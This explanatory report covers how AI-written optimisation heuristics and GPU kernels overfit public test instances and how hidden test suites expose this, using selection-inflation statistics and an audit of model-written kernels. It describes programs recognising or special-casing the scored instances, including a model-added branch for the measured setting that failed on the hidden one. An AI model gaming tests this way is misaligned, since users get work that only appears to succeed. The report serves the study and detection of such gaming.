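# Overfitting to public test instances when AI agents write optimisation heuristics, and how hidden test suites expose it

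## What does it mean for a heuristic to overfit its public instances?

A heuristic is a program or rule that quickly finds good solutions to a hard optimisation problem, with no guarantee that they are optimal. Heuristics help delivery firms plan routes, factories order jobs on machines, and data centres assign work to servers. In recent years, researchers have had AI systems write these programs. A language model proposes code, a computer runs it on a small set of example problems, and the score guides the next proposal. The resulting program can overfit, which means it does well on the examples but no better than its predecessor, or even worse, on other problems.

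### Instances and scores

An instance is one concrete case of a problem. The travelling salesman problem is to find the shortest round trip through a set of cities, and one list of cities with their coordinates is an instance of it. In flow-shop scheduling, every job passes through the same machines in the same order. Here an instance is a table of how long each job needs on each machine, and a solution is an order for the jobs. A heuristic is meant to take any instance of the problem and return a solution.

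For many of these problems nobody knows a method that finds the optimum of a large instance in acceptable time. Judging a proposed solution, on the other hand, takes little work, since one only has to add up the distances. Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues (2023), in *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models*, describe such problems as easy to evaluate and hard to solve, and both halves matter here. Cheap evaluation lets a computer grade thousands of candidate programs without human help. But with the optimum out of reach there is no right answer to compare against, so the grade has to measure how good the solution is. Imajuku, Horie and colleagues (2025), in *ALE-Bench*, draw the same contrast between two kinds of programming contest. In one, judges mark each entry correct or incorrect. In the other, entrants refine a program for anything from four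 hours to two weeks, and the scores can keep rising. (Validity is still pass or fail: a checker throws out a tour that skips a city.)

Raw values are awkward to average. A tour through 40,000 cities is usually far longer than one through 5,000, so a simple total would mostly reflect the biggest instances. Researchers therefore often convert each value into a gap to best known, the percentage by which a solution is worse than the best value on record for that instance. Lv, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *How Good Are Coding Agents at Automatic Algorithm Design?*, write it as

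gap = 100 × (f − b) / b

where f is the value the program reached and b is the record. A schedule that takes 1,030 minutes where the record is 1,000 has a gap of 3%. Lower is better. The record need not be the true optimum, so a program can beat it and earn a negative gap, and a gap of zero does not prove that no better solution exists.

The same program can also score differently on the same instance. Many heuristics make random choices, such as which part of a tour to tear up and rebuild next. A number called the seed fixes the sequence of those choices, so changing the seed changes the tour. In *Pitfalls and Best Practices in Algorithm Configuration*, a guide to the automatic tuning of solver settings, Eggensperger, Lindauer and Hutter (2017) warn against the common habit of fixing one seed to make runs repeatable. A search that always uses the same seed can settle on settings that happen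 to work well with that seed and badly with others. On their scheduling and travelling-salesman tasks, Lv and colleagues run each program ten times per instance and report both the mean and the best result. The best result shows what a user would get by running the program ten times and keeping the best solution.

Time limits also add noise. Heuristics of this kind often keep improving a solution until time runs out, so anything that slows the machine leaves them with fewer search steps and a worse solution. The limit is 2 to 10 seconds per case in most of the contests behind *ALE-Bench*, and an hour for the largest travelling-salesman instances of Lv and colleagues. Because results depend on hardware, Imajuku and colleagues supply scripts that set up a standard rented machine. Even small details can slow a run. Eggensperger and colleagues traced one discrepancy to the length of the instance's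 file path, which changed how the data was laid out in memory. Unstable timing also matters when speed itself is the score, as in benchmarks that ask AI agents to make existing software faster. In *Are Performance-Optimization Benchmarks Reliably Measuring Coding Agents?*, Chen and Sun (2026) warn that leaderboard figures for such benchmarks can mix real gains with timing noise.

### The search loop

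Public instances are the ones on which an AI system can score its program while developing it; papers also call them training or development instances. The system cannot access the hidden suite, also called held-out or private instances, until the program is finished. Public sets tend to be small, partly because scoring takes a lot of computation. Lv and colleagues use 60 flow-shop instances for development and run each ten times, so scoring one version of a program takes 600 runs. Their time limit works out at one to six minutes per run, so a single score can require at least ten hours of processor time, though many runs can go in parallel.

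In the search loop, the system repeatedly proposes a program, scores it on the public instances, and keeps or revises it. The loop begins with a starting program, which is also the baseline for measuring any gain. Researchers often also compare the results with those of a reference solver, an established program designed by humans.

In the older form of the loop, the language model performs one step of a fixed evolutionary procedure. FunSearch, which Romera-Paredes and colleagues built at Google DeepMind, is the standard example. A person writes the scoring function and a skeleton program, leaving out only the function that makes the critical decision.

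1. The procedure draws two stored programs, favouring high scorers and, among equals, shorter ones.
2. It writes them into a prompt in ascending order of score and adds the heading of a third function with no body.
3. The language model fills in the body.
4. An evaluator runs the new program on every public instance. It discards the program if it overruns its time or memory or returns an invalid answer, and otherwise combines the scores into one number, for instance by averaging.
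5. The program goes into the database with its scores, and the next draw begins.

FunSearch also keeps several separate populations, or islands, so that one early success does not crowd out other programs. Every four hours it clears the half of the islands whose best programs score lowest and restarts each with the best program from a surviving island. Later systems follow the same plan. According to *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* (Ishibashi, Yano and Oyamada, 2026), two of them, AlphaEvolve and OpenEvolve, repeat a cycle of parent selection, prompt construction, model call, evaluation and storage hundreds or thousands of times. *RAISE* (2026) describes a variant with four kinds of prompt, which create new programs, combine existing ones or mutate them.

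In this procedure, the public score influences which programs become parents, and it determines which islands survive and which program the user gets at the end. The model receives earlier programs and their ranking, but it doesn't need access to the instances, which stay inside the evaluator.

A coding agent, by contrast, is a language model that is connected to tools such as a file editor and a command line, and that chooses its own steps. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) explains how this works in OpenAI's agent Codex. The software sends the model a prompt, and the model returns either a final message or a request to run a tool. The software runs any requested tool, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again, repeating this until the model returns a final message. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* describes a similar cycle of gathering context, acting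 and verifying, in which each step depends on the results of the previous one. This general mechanism becomes a search loop when somebody gives the agent an optimisation problem, some public instances and a scoring command, with or without an existing solver to improve. The agent then reads the code, edits it, runs the scorer, reads the results and edits again.

As Ishibashi and colleagues point out, an agent can diagnose and repair an error within one session, where the fixed procedure would waste a whole iteration on the failed program. The same freedom gives the agent more ways to fit its code to the public instances. If it has access to the instance files, it can open them, find the one instance that lowers the average, and write a fix for it. It can also run quick partial tests. Lv and colleagues allow 50 full evaluations on their industrial tasks and log partial tests and debugging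 runs separately, so the count of full evaluations understates how often the agent has looked at the public instances.

### A worked example

Online bin packing is simple enough to follow by hand. Items arrive one at a time, each must go into a bin immediately, and the aim is to use as few bins as possible. Suppose every bin holds 10. Best fit, a widely used heuristic, puts each item in the fullest bin that still has room for it and opens a new bin only when the item fits in no open bin.

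The only public instance is the list 4, 4, 6, 6, and each bin holds 10. Best fit puts both 4s into the first bin, which leaves no room for a 6, so each 6 needs its own bin and the total is three. The search loop starts from best fit, as FunSearch did for this problem, and the model proposes adding a ban on pairing two 4s. Each 4 then shares a bin with a 6, and everything fits in two bins. The gap to the best known solution falls from 50% to zero, so the loop keeps the amended rule. The ban has some logic, since it saves room for large items that may come later.

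The hidden instance is 4, 4, 4, 4. Best fit uses two bins. The amended rule uses four.

A poor result on one hidden instance might be bad luck, so it helps to specify how the lists are generated. If the source produces lists of four items, each a 4 or a 6 with equal chance, there are sixteen equally likely lists, and we can run both rules on all of them.

| List | Number of such lists | Fewest possible bins | Best fit | Amended rule |
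|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four 4s | 1 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Three 4s and one 6, any order | 4 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| 4, 4, 6, 6 in that order | 1 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| Two 4s and two 6s, other orders | 5 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| One 4 and three 6s, any order | 4 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Four 6s | 1 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

Best fit is optimal on all of the sixteen lists except the public instance. The amended rule beats best fit only on that list and does worse on five others. Averaged over the source, the gap is about 3% for best fit and about 19% for the amended rule. The loop's scores could not have revealed this, because it scored only the public instance, where the amended rule was clearly better.

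Overfitting is a gain on the public instances that does not appear on fresh instances from the same source, such as a random generator or a company's order book. Eggensperger and colleagues call the equivalent fault in solver settings over-tuning, and they treat over-tuning to instances, to random seeds and to a type of machine as separate pitfalls. They also observe that settings that fail to carry over even to new seeds are unlikely to carry over to new instances.

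The definition assumes that someone will use the program again, which is often not the case in mathematics. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) describes a use of AlphaEvolve in which the evaluator gives each heuristic a fixed time budget and scores the best construction it finds. The goal there is the construction, so a program that finds a record arrangement of 26 circles in a square is a success even if it can do nothing else.

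A drop in score from public to fresh instances also doesn't by itself show that the search chose badly. *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* (Schneider, Bischl and Feurer, 2025), a study of how people choose settings for machine-learning models, distinguishes meta-overfitting from overtuning. Meta-overfitting is the difference between a candidate's true error and its error on the data used for selection. Some is expected wherever data are finite, and it can be harmless because the selection score only has to rank the candidates correctly. Overtuning is the true error of the chosen candidate minus the lowest true error among all the candidates that have led the search so far. It is above zero only if an earlier leader was better than the chosen candidate. This happened in the bin-packing loop, where overtuning was nearly 16 percentage points. If the amended rule had come out at 2% on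 fresh lists, its score would still have been worse than the public zero, but the loop would have been right to prefer it to best fit.

### Why a hidden score can be lower

Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, worked out the bookkeeping for image classifiers, programs that label photographs. They split the difference between a classifier's error on an old test set and on a new one into a sum:

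(old set − old source) + (old source − new source) + (new source − new set)

Adaptation to the old test set enlarges the first term, a change in the source of instances produces the second, and chance variation from drawing a finite sample produces the third. The second term covers both a new source that is harder for every program and one that hurts some programs more than others. For heuristics, these two cases are worth separating.

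Sometimes the hidden instances are harder for every program. The list 6, 6, 6, 6 needs four bins under any rule, twice as many as the amended rule needs on the public list. Counting gaps instead of bins removes this distortion, since both rules then score zero, but others remain. On a larger instance, the same time limit allows less search per city, so the starting program and the reference solver are likely to do worse along with the new program. A small hidden suite can also be hard by chance.

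Selection can also cause overfitting. Among many candidates of equal true quality, some will happen to score better on a small set of public instances, and the loop keeps those. The part of the public score that comes from this choice is selection inflation, and it tends to grow with the number of candidates tried. It can occur even when the winning code contains nothing suspicious. Eggensperger and colleagues add that the danger is greater when the instances are heterogeneous, meaning that what works on some does not work on the rest, because a small set then represents the whole poorly.

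Hidden instances may also differ from the public ones in size, structure or statistics. This is called distribution shift, and it can make a program fail even if it works well on instances from the original source. Suppose every list from one warehouse consists of some 4s followed by an equal number of 6s. The ban on pairing 4s is always right for that warehouse, and fresh lists from it would confirm the gain. If a different warehouse then supplies the list 4, 4, 4, 4, the amended rule fails because of distribution shift rather than overfitting.

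Published criticisms of these methods do not always distinguish between the two explanations. *DHEvo* (2025), a paper on evolving heuristics for mixed-integer programs (optimisation problems in which some quantities must be whole numbers), argues that current methods train on a limited set of specific instances and produce algorithms that excel on similar instances but generalise poorly to others of the same class. The cause could be selection on too small a sample, or it could equally be a class so broad that the public instances cover only a narrow part of it. The results in the bin-packing case are consistent with both explanations, so telling them apart requires fresh instances from a known source and the scores of more than one program.

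## How does repeated scoring on a few instances inflate the score?

Selection inflation is the part of a winner's public score that comes from luck. Its size depends on how the candidates are produced. If someone writes all of them before seeing any scores, we can calculate the inflation with elementary statistics. It is much harder to limit when each score influences the next program, as in a search loop.

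### Selection by luck

Suppose scores run from 0 to 100 and higher is better. One can split the score of candidate program c on instance i into three parts:

score(c, i) = q(c) + d(i) + e(c, i)

Here q(c) is the candidate program's true quality, its average score over all the instances the source could produce. The term d(i) is the instance's difficulty, which raises or lowers every candidate's score by the same amount. The remaining term, e(c, i), is the candidate's own deviation on that instance, with standard deviation s. In the bin-packing example, the ban on pairing two 4s had a large favourable deviation on the list 4, 4, 6, 6.

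Averaging over N independent instances shrinks the standard deviation of the last part to s/√N. Now let the loop try n candidates that are all equally good, with independent and normally distributed deviations, and keep the one with the highest average. The expected selection inflation is

inflation = (s/√N) × M(n)

where M(n) is the expected maximum of n draws from a standard normal distribution. It is about 1.54 for 10 draws, 2.51 for 100 and 3.24 for 1,000. Since the candidates are equally good, the winner's lead is entirely luck, and on fresh instances one should expect it to vanish. With s at 5 points, the formula gives these values:

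| Candidates tried | 10 instances | 60 instances | 200 instances |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.4 points | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| 100 | 4.0 | 1.6 | 0.9 |
| 1,000 | 5.1 | 2.1 | 1.1 |

A team that tries 100 candidate programs on ten instances and reports a gain of 4 points has therefore reported no more than luck alone would produce on average. The number of instances affects the inflation more than the number of candidates does. Quadrupling the instances halves the inflation, whereas going from 100 candidates to 1,000 raises it by only 29%. About two-thirds more instances would offset that increase.

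Repeating runs with different random seeds removes only part of the deviation. The part that comes from the program's random choices averages out, but the part that reflects how well the program suits the instance stays the same however many runs are made. If the random part has a standard deviation of 3 points and the lasting part 4, the total is 5 for a single run and still about 4.1 for the average of ten. N therefore stays at 60 even though Lv and colleagues made ten runs on each flow-shop instance.

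The difficulty term d(i) adds the same amount to every candidate's average, so it cannot change which one wins and does not enter the formula. An easy public set raises every score, including the starting program's, and subtracting the starting program's score on the same instances removes this distortion. The selection inflation remains, because choosing the winner by its score favours lucky candidates, and the starting program was not chosen that way.

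Candidates in a real loop are rarely independent. Many are copies of a parent with one line changed, so they do well and badly on the same instances. The deviation they share cancels when they are compared, just as instance difficulty does, so only the differences between their deviations contribute to the inflation. If the deviations of every pair of candidates have a correlation of 0.9, the inflation falls to √(1 − 0.9), or about 32%, of the value in the table. A hundred near-copies scored on ten instances would then give about 1.3 points of inflation instead of 4.0.

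Real differences in quality also reduce the inflation. The winner's deviation can never exceed the largest deviation among the candidates, so the formula for equally good candidates gives an upper limit for any fixed list with the same deviations. Suppose the true quality of the hundred candidates is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 3 points, and each is again scored on ten instances. The winner will then lead the average candidate by about 8.5 points on the public score, of which 6.7 come from real quality and 1.9 from luck. Selection on a small set can work well if the candidates differ enough, but it works less well late in a search, when the remaining improvements are small and the noise is as large as before.

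### Over-tuning before language models

Researchers met this problem in algorithm configuration, the task of having computers choose a solver's settings. CPLEX, a commercial solver for mixed-integer programs, had about 80 settings in version 10. *ParamILS* (Hutter, Hoos and colleagues, 2014; first published in a journal in 2009) automated the choice with a program that repeatedly changes one setting, keeps changes that improve performance on a set of training instances, and sometimes jumps to a random setting to escape dead ends. The candidates are lists of settings instead of programs, but the search likewise uses the score to choose among them.

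They call the training score a biased estimate because it comes from the same instances used to select the winner. They compute the final grade on a hidden suite with fresh random seeds. They warn that a small training set risks over-tuning, while scoring every candidate on an enormous one would make the search unreasonably slow.

Their compromise, FocusedILS, gives most of the runs to promising candidates. A new candidate starts with few runs, and the program compares it with its rival only on instances and seeds that both have faced. This cancels d(i), so a candidate can't win just because its first instances were easy. A candidate that wins then receives bonus runs, one for each candidate examined since the last improvement. If it won by luck, it has to do well on these further instances too to keep the lead.

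Hutter and colleagues prove that this procedure eventually finds the best settings if the cost estimates converge to the true costs as runs accumulate. With a fixed, finite training set, the estimates generally do not converge to the true costs, because more runs measure performance on that set more precisely but do not remove the difference between the set and its source. Schneider and colleagues trace warnings about over-tuning in this field back to 2004.

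How many instances would be enough? Gupta and Roughgarden (2015), in *A PAC Approach to Application-Specific Algorithm Selection*, treat the choice of a heuristic as a problem of learning from examples. Instances come independently from an unknown source, and a learner picks the algorithm with the best average on m of them. By a standard theorem of learning theory, every algorithm in the family has a sample average within ε of its true average, with probability at least 1 − δ, if

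m ≥ c × (H/ε)² × (D + ln(1/δ))

H is the highest possible score, c is a constant, and D is the family's pseudo-dimension. The winner then scores within 2ε of the best algorithm in the family.

The pseudo-dimension, D, measures how freely the family can do well on some instances and badly on others. We give each instance in a group a pass mark. If, for every subset of the group, some algorithm in the family passes on exactly those instances, the family can fit any pattern of passes and failures in the group, including one that arises by chance. D is the size of the largest group for which we can choose pass marks that make this true.

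D is small for simple families. In the knapsack problem, for example, one chooses the most valuable set of items that fits a given capacity. A greedy rule can rank items by value divided by size to the power p, and add them in that order while they fit. Although p can take infinitely many values, any two items swap places at most once as p rises. A group of g instances with n items each involves at most (gn)² comparisons between items, so the values of p fall into at most (gn)² + 1 ranges, and the rule behaves identically on the whole group for all values within a range. There are 2^g possible subsets of the group, and passing on exactly the instances in each one requires a different behaviour. Therefore g can be at most 22 with 100 items per instance, and at most 36 with 10,000.

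Gupta and Roughgarden show that D grows only with the logarithm of the number of items for such one-parameter greedy rules, and they prove a similar result for local search, which improves a solution by small swaps. They apply this to the US communications regulator's 2016 auction of broadcast spectrum, whose designers chose a greedy rule by trial and error on synthetic instances. The theorem justifies that approach after the fact, provided the family of rules is simple enough.

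Free-form code is not a simple family in this sense. For a finite set of programs, D is at most the base-2 logarithm of the number of programs. There are 2^14,000 strings of 2,000 characters over an alphabet of 128 symbols, so for programs of that length the upper limit on D is 14,000 instead of a few dozen. D may be far lower, since most of those strings are not working programs and many of the rest behave alike. But nobody has a small value of D to put into the formula, so the theorem gives no useful assurance to someone who lets a language model rewrite a solver and scores the result on 20 instances.

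### When each score shapes the next program

In the examples so far, the candidates did not depend on the scores. A search loop builds each program on the results of earlier ones, so luck can accumulate. Suppose a loop tests 40 small changes, none of which truly helps or hurts, and each moves the public average by a random amount with a standard deviation of half a point. Keeping only the change that raised the score most inflates it by about 1.1 points. With the same 40 tests, keeping every change that raised the score, roughly 20 of them at 0.4 points each, inflates it by about 8 points if their effects add up.

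Gallego (2026), in *Gaming Without an Attacker*, gives a limit on how far this can go. The limit depends on how much information the loop receives, whatever the method that writes the programs. In the set-up, the evaluator holds N instances drawn independently from a source. In each round the search proposes a program, using only earlier feedback and its own random choices, and receives an answer from a finite list of possible answers. A bare "better" or "not better" is one bit, and a full-precision number is 64 bits. Let k be the total number of bits over the whole search, B the range between the lowest and highest possible score, and β the risk of error one will accept. Then, with probability at least 1 − β, no program in the search has a public score more than r above its true score, where

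r = B × √( ((k + 1) ln 2 + ln(1/β)) / (2N) )

The proof fixes the search's random choices, so the next program depends only on the answers received so far. All possible searches then form a tree that branches at every answer. With k bits of feedback, the tree contains at most 2^(k+1) programs, counting the starting program. Every program in the tree is determined before the instances are drawn, so Hoeffding's inequality applies to each. The chance that a given program's public average exceeds its true score by more than r is therefore at most exp(−2Nr²/B²). Summing this bound over all the programs in the tree and setting the total equal to β gives the formula. Gallego also checked the argument in the proof language Lean, taking two classical inequalities, including Hoeffding's, as given.

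In an adaptive search, r must account for the programs the search might have tried as well as those it did. Ten rounds involve at most eleven programs, including the starting program, but the tree allows for 2,048. For a fixed list of programs, r grows with the square root of the logarithm of their number, whereas in a search with one bit per round it grows faster, with the square root of the number of rounds.

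Gallego works out the case of ten rounds and three instances at 95% confidence. Each task in the paper's experiments has three instances. The first and last rows below are Gallego's, and the middle row applies the same formula to a search that receives one average score per round.

| Feedback in each of ten rounds | Total bits | r with 3 instances | Instances needed for r = 0.1B |
|---|---|---|---|
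| Better or not | 10 | 1.33B | about 530 |
| One 64-bit average | 640 | 8.6B | about 22,000 |
| A 64-bit number for each of 3 instances | 1,920 | 14.9B | about 67,000 |

A value of r above B guarantees nothing, because no score can be wrong by more than the whole range. With three instances, even the one-bit search has no guarantee. The 67,000 in the last row also assumes that the feedback stays at 1,920 bits. If the evaluator returned a number for each of the 67,000 instances, k would grow in proportion to N, so r would stay at about 14.9B however many instances were added. Rules that release less feedback can restore a guarantee, but a coding agent uses per-instance scores to find out where its program is weak.

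The limit is tight up to a constant factor, at least if programs can tell instances apart. Gallego proves this by constructing a search that reaches the same rate of inflation. The proof assumes that some visible feature sorts instances into m equally likely groups, where m is even and at most N/4. It also assumes that, for any choice of groups, one can write a program that scores a fixed amount σ above a base score on some groups, σ below it on others, and the base score on the rest. A program could do this by computing a number from the input file and branching to a good or a bad routine.

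1. The search arranges the groups in pairs.
2. For each pair it submits a program that does well on one group and badly on the other, and asks whether this beats a reference program that always earns the base score.
3. The answer reveals which of the two groups has more members in the public set.
4. The final program does well on the larger group of every pair and badly on the smaller.

On fresh instances the two groups of a pair are equally common, so the gains and losses cancel and the program's true score is exactly the base score. On the public instances its expected score is higher by at least (σ/8) × √(m/N), after a search that used only m/2 bits. With N = 48 instances in m = 12 groups, the search needs only six yes-or-no answers. If σ is half the score range, the theorem guarantees an average inflation of at least about 3 points on a 100-point scale. Gallego's simulation of this search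 gave about 14 points.

Inflation can be much smaller when a program can single out instances only by naming particular values, such as one exact problem size, and the source draws from so many values that each is very unlikely. Gallego proves that the inflation from such programs is at most 2σL × √(p/N), where L is the number of values the program names and p is the probability of the most likely value. With sizes drawn from about 100,000 possibilities, naming 128 of them gains almost nothing. The bound doesn't cover programs that branch on a range, such as all sizes above the median, and ranges can divide any source into equally likely groups. In a simulation with 25,600 equally likely values, naming single values produced about 2% of the benchmark inflation, while sorting them into ranges produced 79%.

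Neither the upper nor the lower limit predicts a typical run. The upper limit holds for every possible search, including one designed to exploit the feedback, and it allows deviations as large as the whole score range. For ten one-bit rounds on 200 instances, it gives 16 points on a 100-point scale, whereas picking the best of ten equally good programs in the earlier table inflates the score by half a point on the same number of instances. A real loop will usually fall between these two figures. The lower limit proves that a bad case exists but not that a language model will find it, although Gallego also audited programs in which models had written branches for particular test settings without being told to. Both theorems require instances drawn independently from a source. Public benchmark files are often collections assembled by hand, and Gallego's own tasks use a fixed grid of settings,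 so the theorems do not strictly cover either.

### How often does tuning go too far?

Measured overtuning is less severe than the worst case. Schneider and colleagues re-analysed seven published collections of runs from tuning machine-learning models by random search or over a fixed grid. To compare runs, they divide each run's overtuning by the largest true improvement that any leader achieved over the first setting. A value of 0.1 means that the run lost a tenth of the best improvement it had found, and a value of 1 means that its final choice is no better than the first setting tried.

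About 60% of the runs had no overtuning, and 70% had a value below 0.1. About 10% had a value above 1, which the study calls severe. These percentages exclude the 38.5% of runs in which no leader improved the test score by more than 0.001, because dividing by a number so close to zero gives meaningless ratios. Severe cases therefore make up about 6% of all runs, with the excluded runs left unclassified. The collections also differ widely. One, on small neural networks, had almost no overtuning, while two others had overtuning in more than half of their runs and severe overtuning in more than 15%.

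The study's measure of overtuning is probably too high. True error is unknown, so the study estimates it on a separate test set and takes the lowest estimate among all the leaders. Taking the lowest favours leaders that did well on the test set by luck. A run whose leaders were all equally good would still show some overtuning, because one of them would happen to do best on the test set.

For one collection, Schneider and colleagues fitted a statistical model to 14,400 random-search runs of 500 trials each. Longer tuning raised the odds of overtuning, but the effect levelled off, and the fitted curve peaked at roughly three-quarters of the budget. Using 5,000 data points instead of 500 cut the odds by about half. Replacing a single split of the data with five repetitions of five-fold cross-validation, in which each part of the data takes a turn as the selection set, cut them by almost 40%.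 The type of model being tuned had a larger effect than either change, with odds about five times as high for CatBoost, a flexible method that combines many decision trees, as for a simple linear model.

Adaptive search did less harm than the theory allows when Schneider and colleagues compared random search with two methods that use earlier scores to choose the next setting. In runs of 250 trials, both adaptive methods had slightly higher odds of any overtuning, but when it occurred, it was about a quarter smaller. One of them, HEBO, also ended with settings whose test performance was closer to the best in its run. The study suggests this may be because the adaptive methods fit a smooth curve through the noisy scores, which gives one lucky result less weight; a language model that reads a list of scores has no such smoothing built in.

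Overtuning is not always a reason to search less. In the study's example, a run ends with a true error of 22% after passing over an earlier leader whose true error was 20%. A run that tries only one setting has no overtuning by definition, but it is clearly the worse choice if its error is 35%.

These findings concern settings for models that learn from hundreds or thousands of data points. A heuristic search may have only 20 instances, and its candidates are arbitrary programs. Having fewer instances and more flexible candidates would probably increase overtuning, so the 10% figure is not a safe estimate for AI-written heuristics.

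### Choosing agent designs on 90 noisy answers

*Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (Gideoni, Risi and Gal, 2026) studies a setting closer to this report's, because language models write the candidate programs. Each candidate is a scaffold, a program that arranges several calls to a small language model to answer questions from AIME, a mathematics contest for school students. The search selects scaffolds by their scores on the 30 questions of the 2024 contest. It asks each question three times, so each score is based on 90 answers. The 2025 questions are the hidden test.

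The study compared two evolutionary systems, ADAS and ShinkaEvolve, with plain random sampling, in which a language model writes 50 working scaffolds from the same prompt without seeing any scores and the highest-scoring one is kept. For all three methods, accuracy fell by more than 10 percentage points between the 2024 and the 2025 questions. The study also tested a handwritten majority-vote scaffold, which asks the model the same question five or ten times and takes the most common answer. Its accuracy fell by about 5 points. No search had selected this scaffold for its score, so its fall roughly measures how much harder the 2025 questions were, which is d(i) in the earlier formula. The other methods' additional fall of 5 points or more is consistent with selection.

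The formula for selection by luck gives a similar number. Gideoni and colleagues estimate that reducing the standard deviation of a scaffold's accuracy to half a point would take about 60 attempts at each question, which implies a standard deviation of about 2.2 points with three attempts. The expected maximum of 50 standard normal draws is 2.25, so the best of 50 equally good scaffolds would look about 5 points too good. This is only a rough check, since the noise estimate comes from a majority-vote scaffold on the 2025 questions and real scaffolds are not equally good. It suggests that luck in a single round of selection can account for most of the excess without adaptation. Random sampling, whose search never received a score, had the same kind of fall.

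Re-scoring supports this explanation. When Gideoni and colleagues ran the selected scaffolds ten times on each question, the accuracies on the 2024 questions were lower than those reported during the search. The questions were the same, so their difficulty cannot explain the drop. ShinkaEvolve's apparent difference from random sampling also disappeared. A run of its scaffold had an estimated 49% probability of beating a run of the one found by random sampling. On the hidden questions, all the automatically found scaffolds had scored below the plain majority vote.

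The study then tested a remedy, an evaluation cascade that scores every scaffold on a few answers and re-scores only the top fifth with more repetitions, at about half the estimated cost of scoring every scaffold thoroughly. With this cascade and a selection rule that compares whole distributions of scores instead of averages, random sampling found a scaffold that did about as well on the hidden questions as the ten-fold majority vote.

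The same study also tests optimisation heuristics on ten problems from the smaller version of *ALE-Bench*, with each method writing 50 programs per problem. Random sampling and a slightly more elaborate baseline, which shows the model a few earlier programs, each beat ShinkaEvolve on eight of the ten. Gideoni and colleagues consider the noise in these scores low enough to do without a cascade. This is fair for run-to-run noise, which three evaluations of the same program can measure. But repeated runs on the same instances cannot measure how well the program happens to suit those instances. In the formula, that part of the deviation shrinks only with more instances.

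## When does a program recognise the test instances instead of solving the problem?

A program can also gain on the public instances by recognising them. In instance recognition, the code detects, explicitly or in effect, the instances or settings used to score it, and behaves differently as a result. The gain there is real and repeatable.

### From tuning to recognition

There is no sharp line between ordinary tuning and recognising the test instances. Suppose an agent is writing a flow-shop program, and all the public instances have 20 machines, between 50 and 200 jobs, and similar workloads on every machine. The agent makes the search restart after 5,000 steps without improvement because that number gives the best public score. Every such program has constants, and someone has to choose them using some set of instances. But with 1,000 jobs, the restart may come too early.

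Next, the agent removes a step that looks for the busiest machine, since the step only slows the program down when machines are evenly loaded. The program now relies on the statistics of the public instances, even though no line of its code refers to them, so it will do badly in a factory with one slow machine.

The agent could also add a branch that runs a carefully tuned search if the instance has 20 machines and otherwise sorts the jobs by a simple rule. The program still returns a valid schedule for any instance, but a good one only for instances with 20 machines. In the most extreme case, the program stores the best job order found for each public instance and looks it up by the first few numbers in the file, so it no longer does any scheduling on those instances.

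A reader of the code would notice the branch and the lookup table. The constant and the missing step look like normal programming.

### An audit of GPU programs

Gallego, whose limits on score inflation appeared in the previous section, also audited what search loops produce in practice. The audit covers GPU kernels, which are small programs that run on a graphics processor, rather than scheduling or packing heuristics. A kernel must return a correct answer and is scored on speed, whereas a heuristic is scored on the quality of its solution.

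The audit covers Metal-Sci, a suite of ten tasks from scientific computing, and Metal-ZK, a suite of twelve from cryptography. Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 wrote the kernels. For each task and model, the loop began with a working but slow kernel and ran for 10 to 15 rounds. In each round the model proposed a new kernel, and the loop kept it only if it scored higher than the current one. The score was the geometric mean of the kernel's speeds at three settings, each as a fraction of what the hardware allows, and any wrong output reduced it to zero. The model then received the speed and correctness at each of these settings. Gallego kept another setting hidden and scored only the final kernel on it, once.

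Of 65 completed searches, 53 produced a win, meaning a final kernel at least 1.05 times as fast as the starting one on the measured settings. Sixteen of the 53 wins (30%) did not transfer to the hidden setting, where the kernel either gave wrong output or missed the same 1.05 threshold. Six of these failures came from Opus 4.7, six from GPT-5.5 and four from Gemini. The rate is imprecise with so few cases, and a 95% interval would run from about 20% to 44% even if the wins were independent.

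The hidden settings in Metal-Sci changed the problem size, and nearly all of those in Metal-ZK changed something that had stayed constant throughout the search. The 30% therefore measures failure under distribution shift, rather than on new settings drawn from the same source as the measured ones. The test is still fair, because the task descriptions asked for kernels that work for any value of the parameters.

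One of the tasks is a step in a cryptographic proof called sumcheck, in which the kernel multiplies matching entries from d tables and adds up the products. All the measured settings had d = 2. In the fourth round, Opus 4.7 added a branch that runs a hand-arranged sequence of three multiplications when d = 2. For any other d, the kernel runs a general loop that the search never improved. With this change, the kernel was 8.14 times as fast as the starting kernel on the measured settings. The hidden setting had d = 3 and used arithmetic modulo a different prime, and the kernel ran at 0.90 times the speed of the starting kernel.

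A kernel can fail in the same way without any branch. For carry-less multiplication, an operation used in encryption, Opus 4.7 rewrote a shared subroutine to look up partial results in a small table. In the measured settings, which use the subroutine three times per thread, the kernel ran 2.10 times as fast as before. The hidden setting uses it fifteen times per thread, which overfilled the processor's registers, its fastest memory, and the kernel ran at only 0.34 times its original speed. The output was still correct, so a hidden test that checked only correctness would have missed the slowdown.

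Gallego graded all sixteen failures by cause.

| Why the win did not transfer | Wins | Example | Speed-up, measured settings | Speed-up, hidden setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tuning to a branch or context | 9 | Sumcheck, Opus 4.7 | 8.14 | 0.90 |
| Wrong code on an unmeasured path | 2 | Table lookup proof, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36.5 | Wrong output |
| Strategy suited to the measured data or sizes | 3 | Sorting points into buckets, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6.87 | 1.02 |
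| Harmless saturation | 2 | 3D wave simulation, Opus 4.7 | 1.26 | 1.00 |

Each grade has a plausible counterpart in packing or scheduling. These counterparts are illustrations, not cases from the audit.

The counterpart for tuning to a branch is the flow-shop program with its special case for 20 machines. The counterpart for tuning to a context could be a travelling-salesman program that stores the distance between every pair of cities in a table. The table speeds up the search with 1,000 cities, but with 40,000 it has 1.6 billion entries, and the program may run out of memory or complete few search steps before the time limit.

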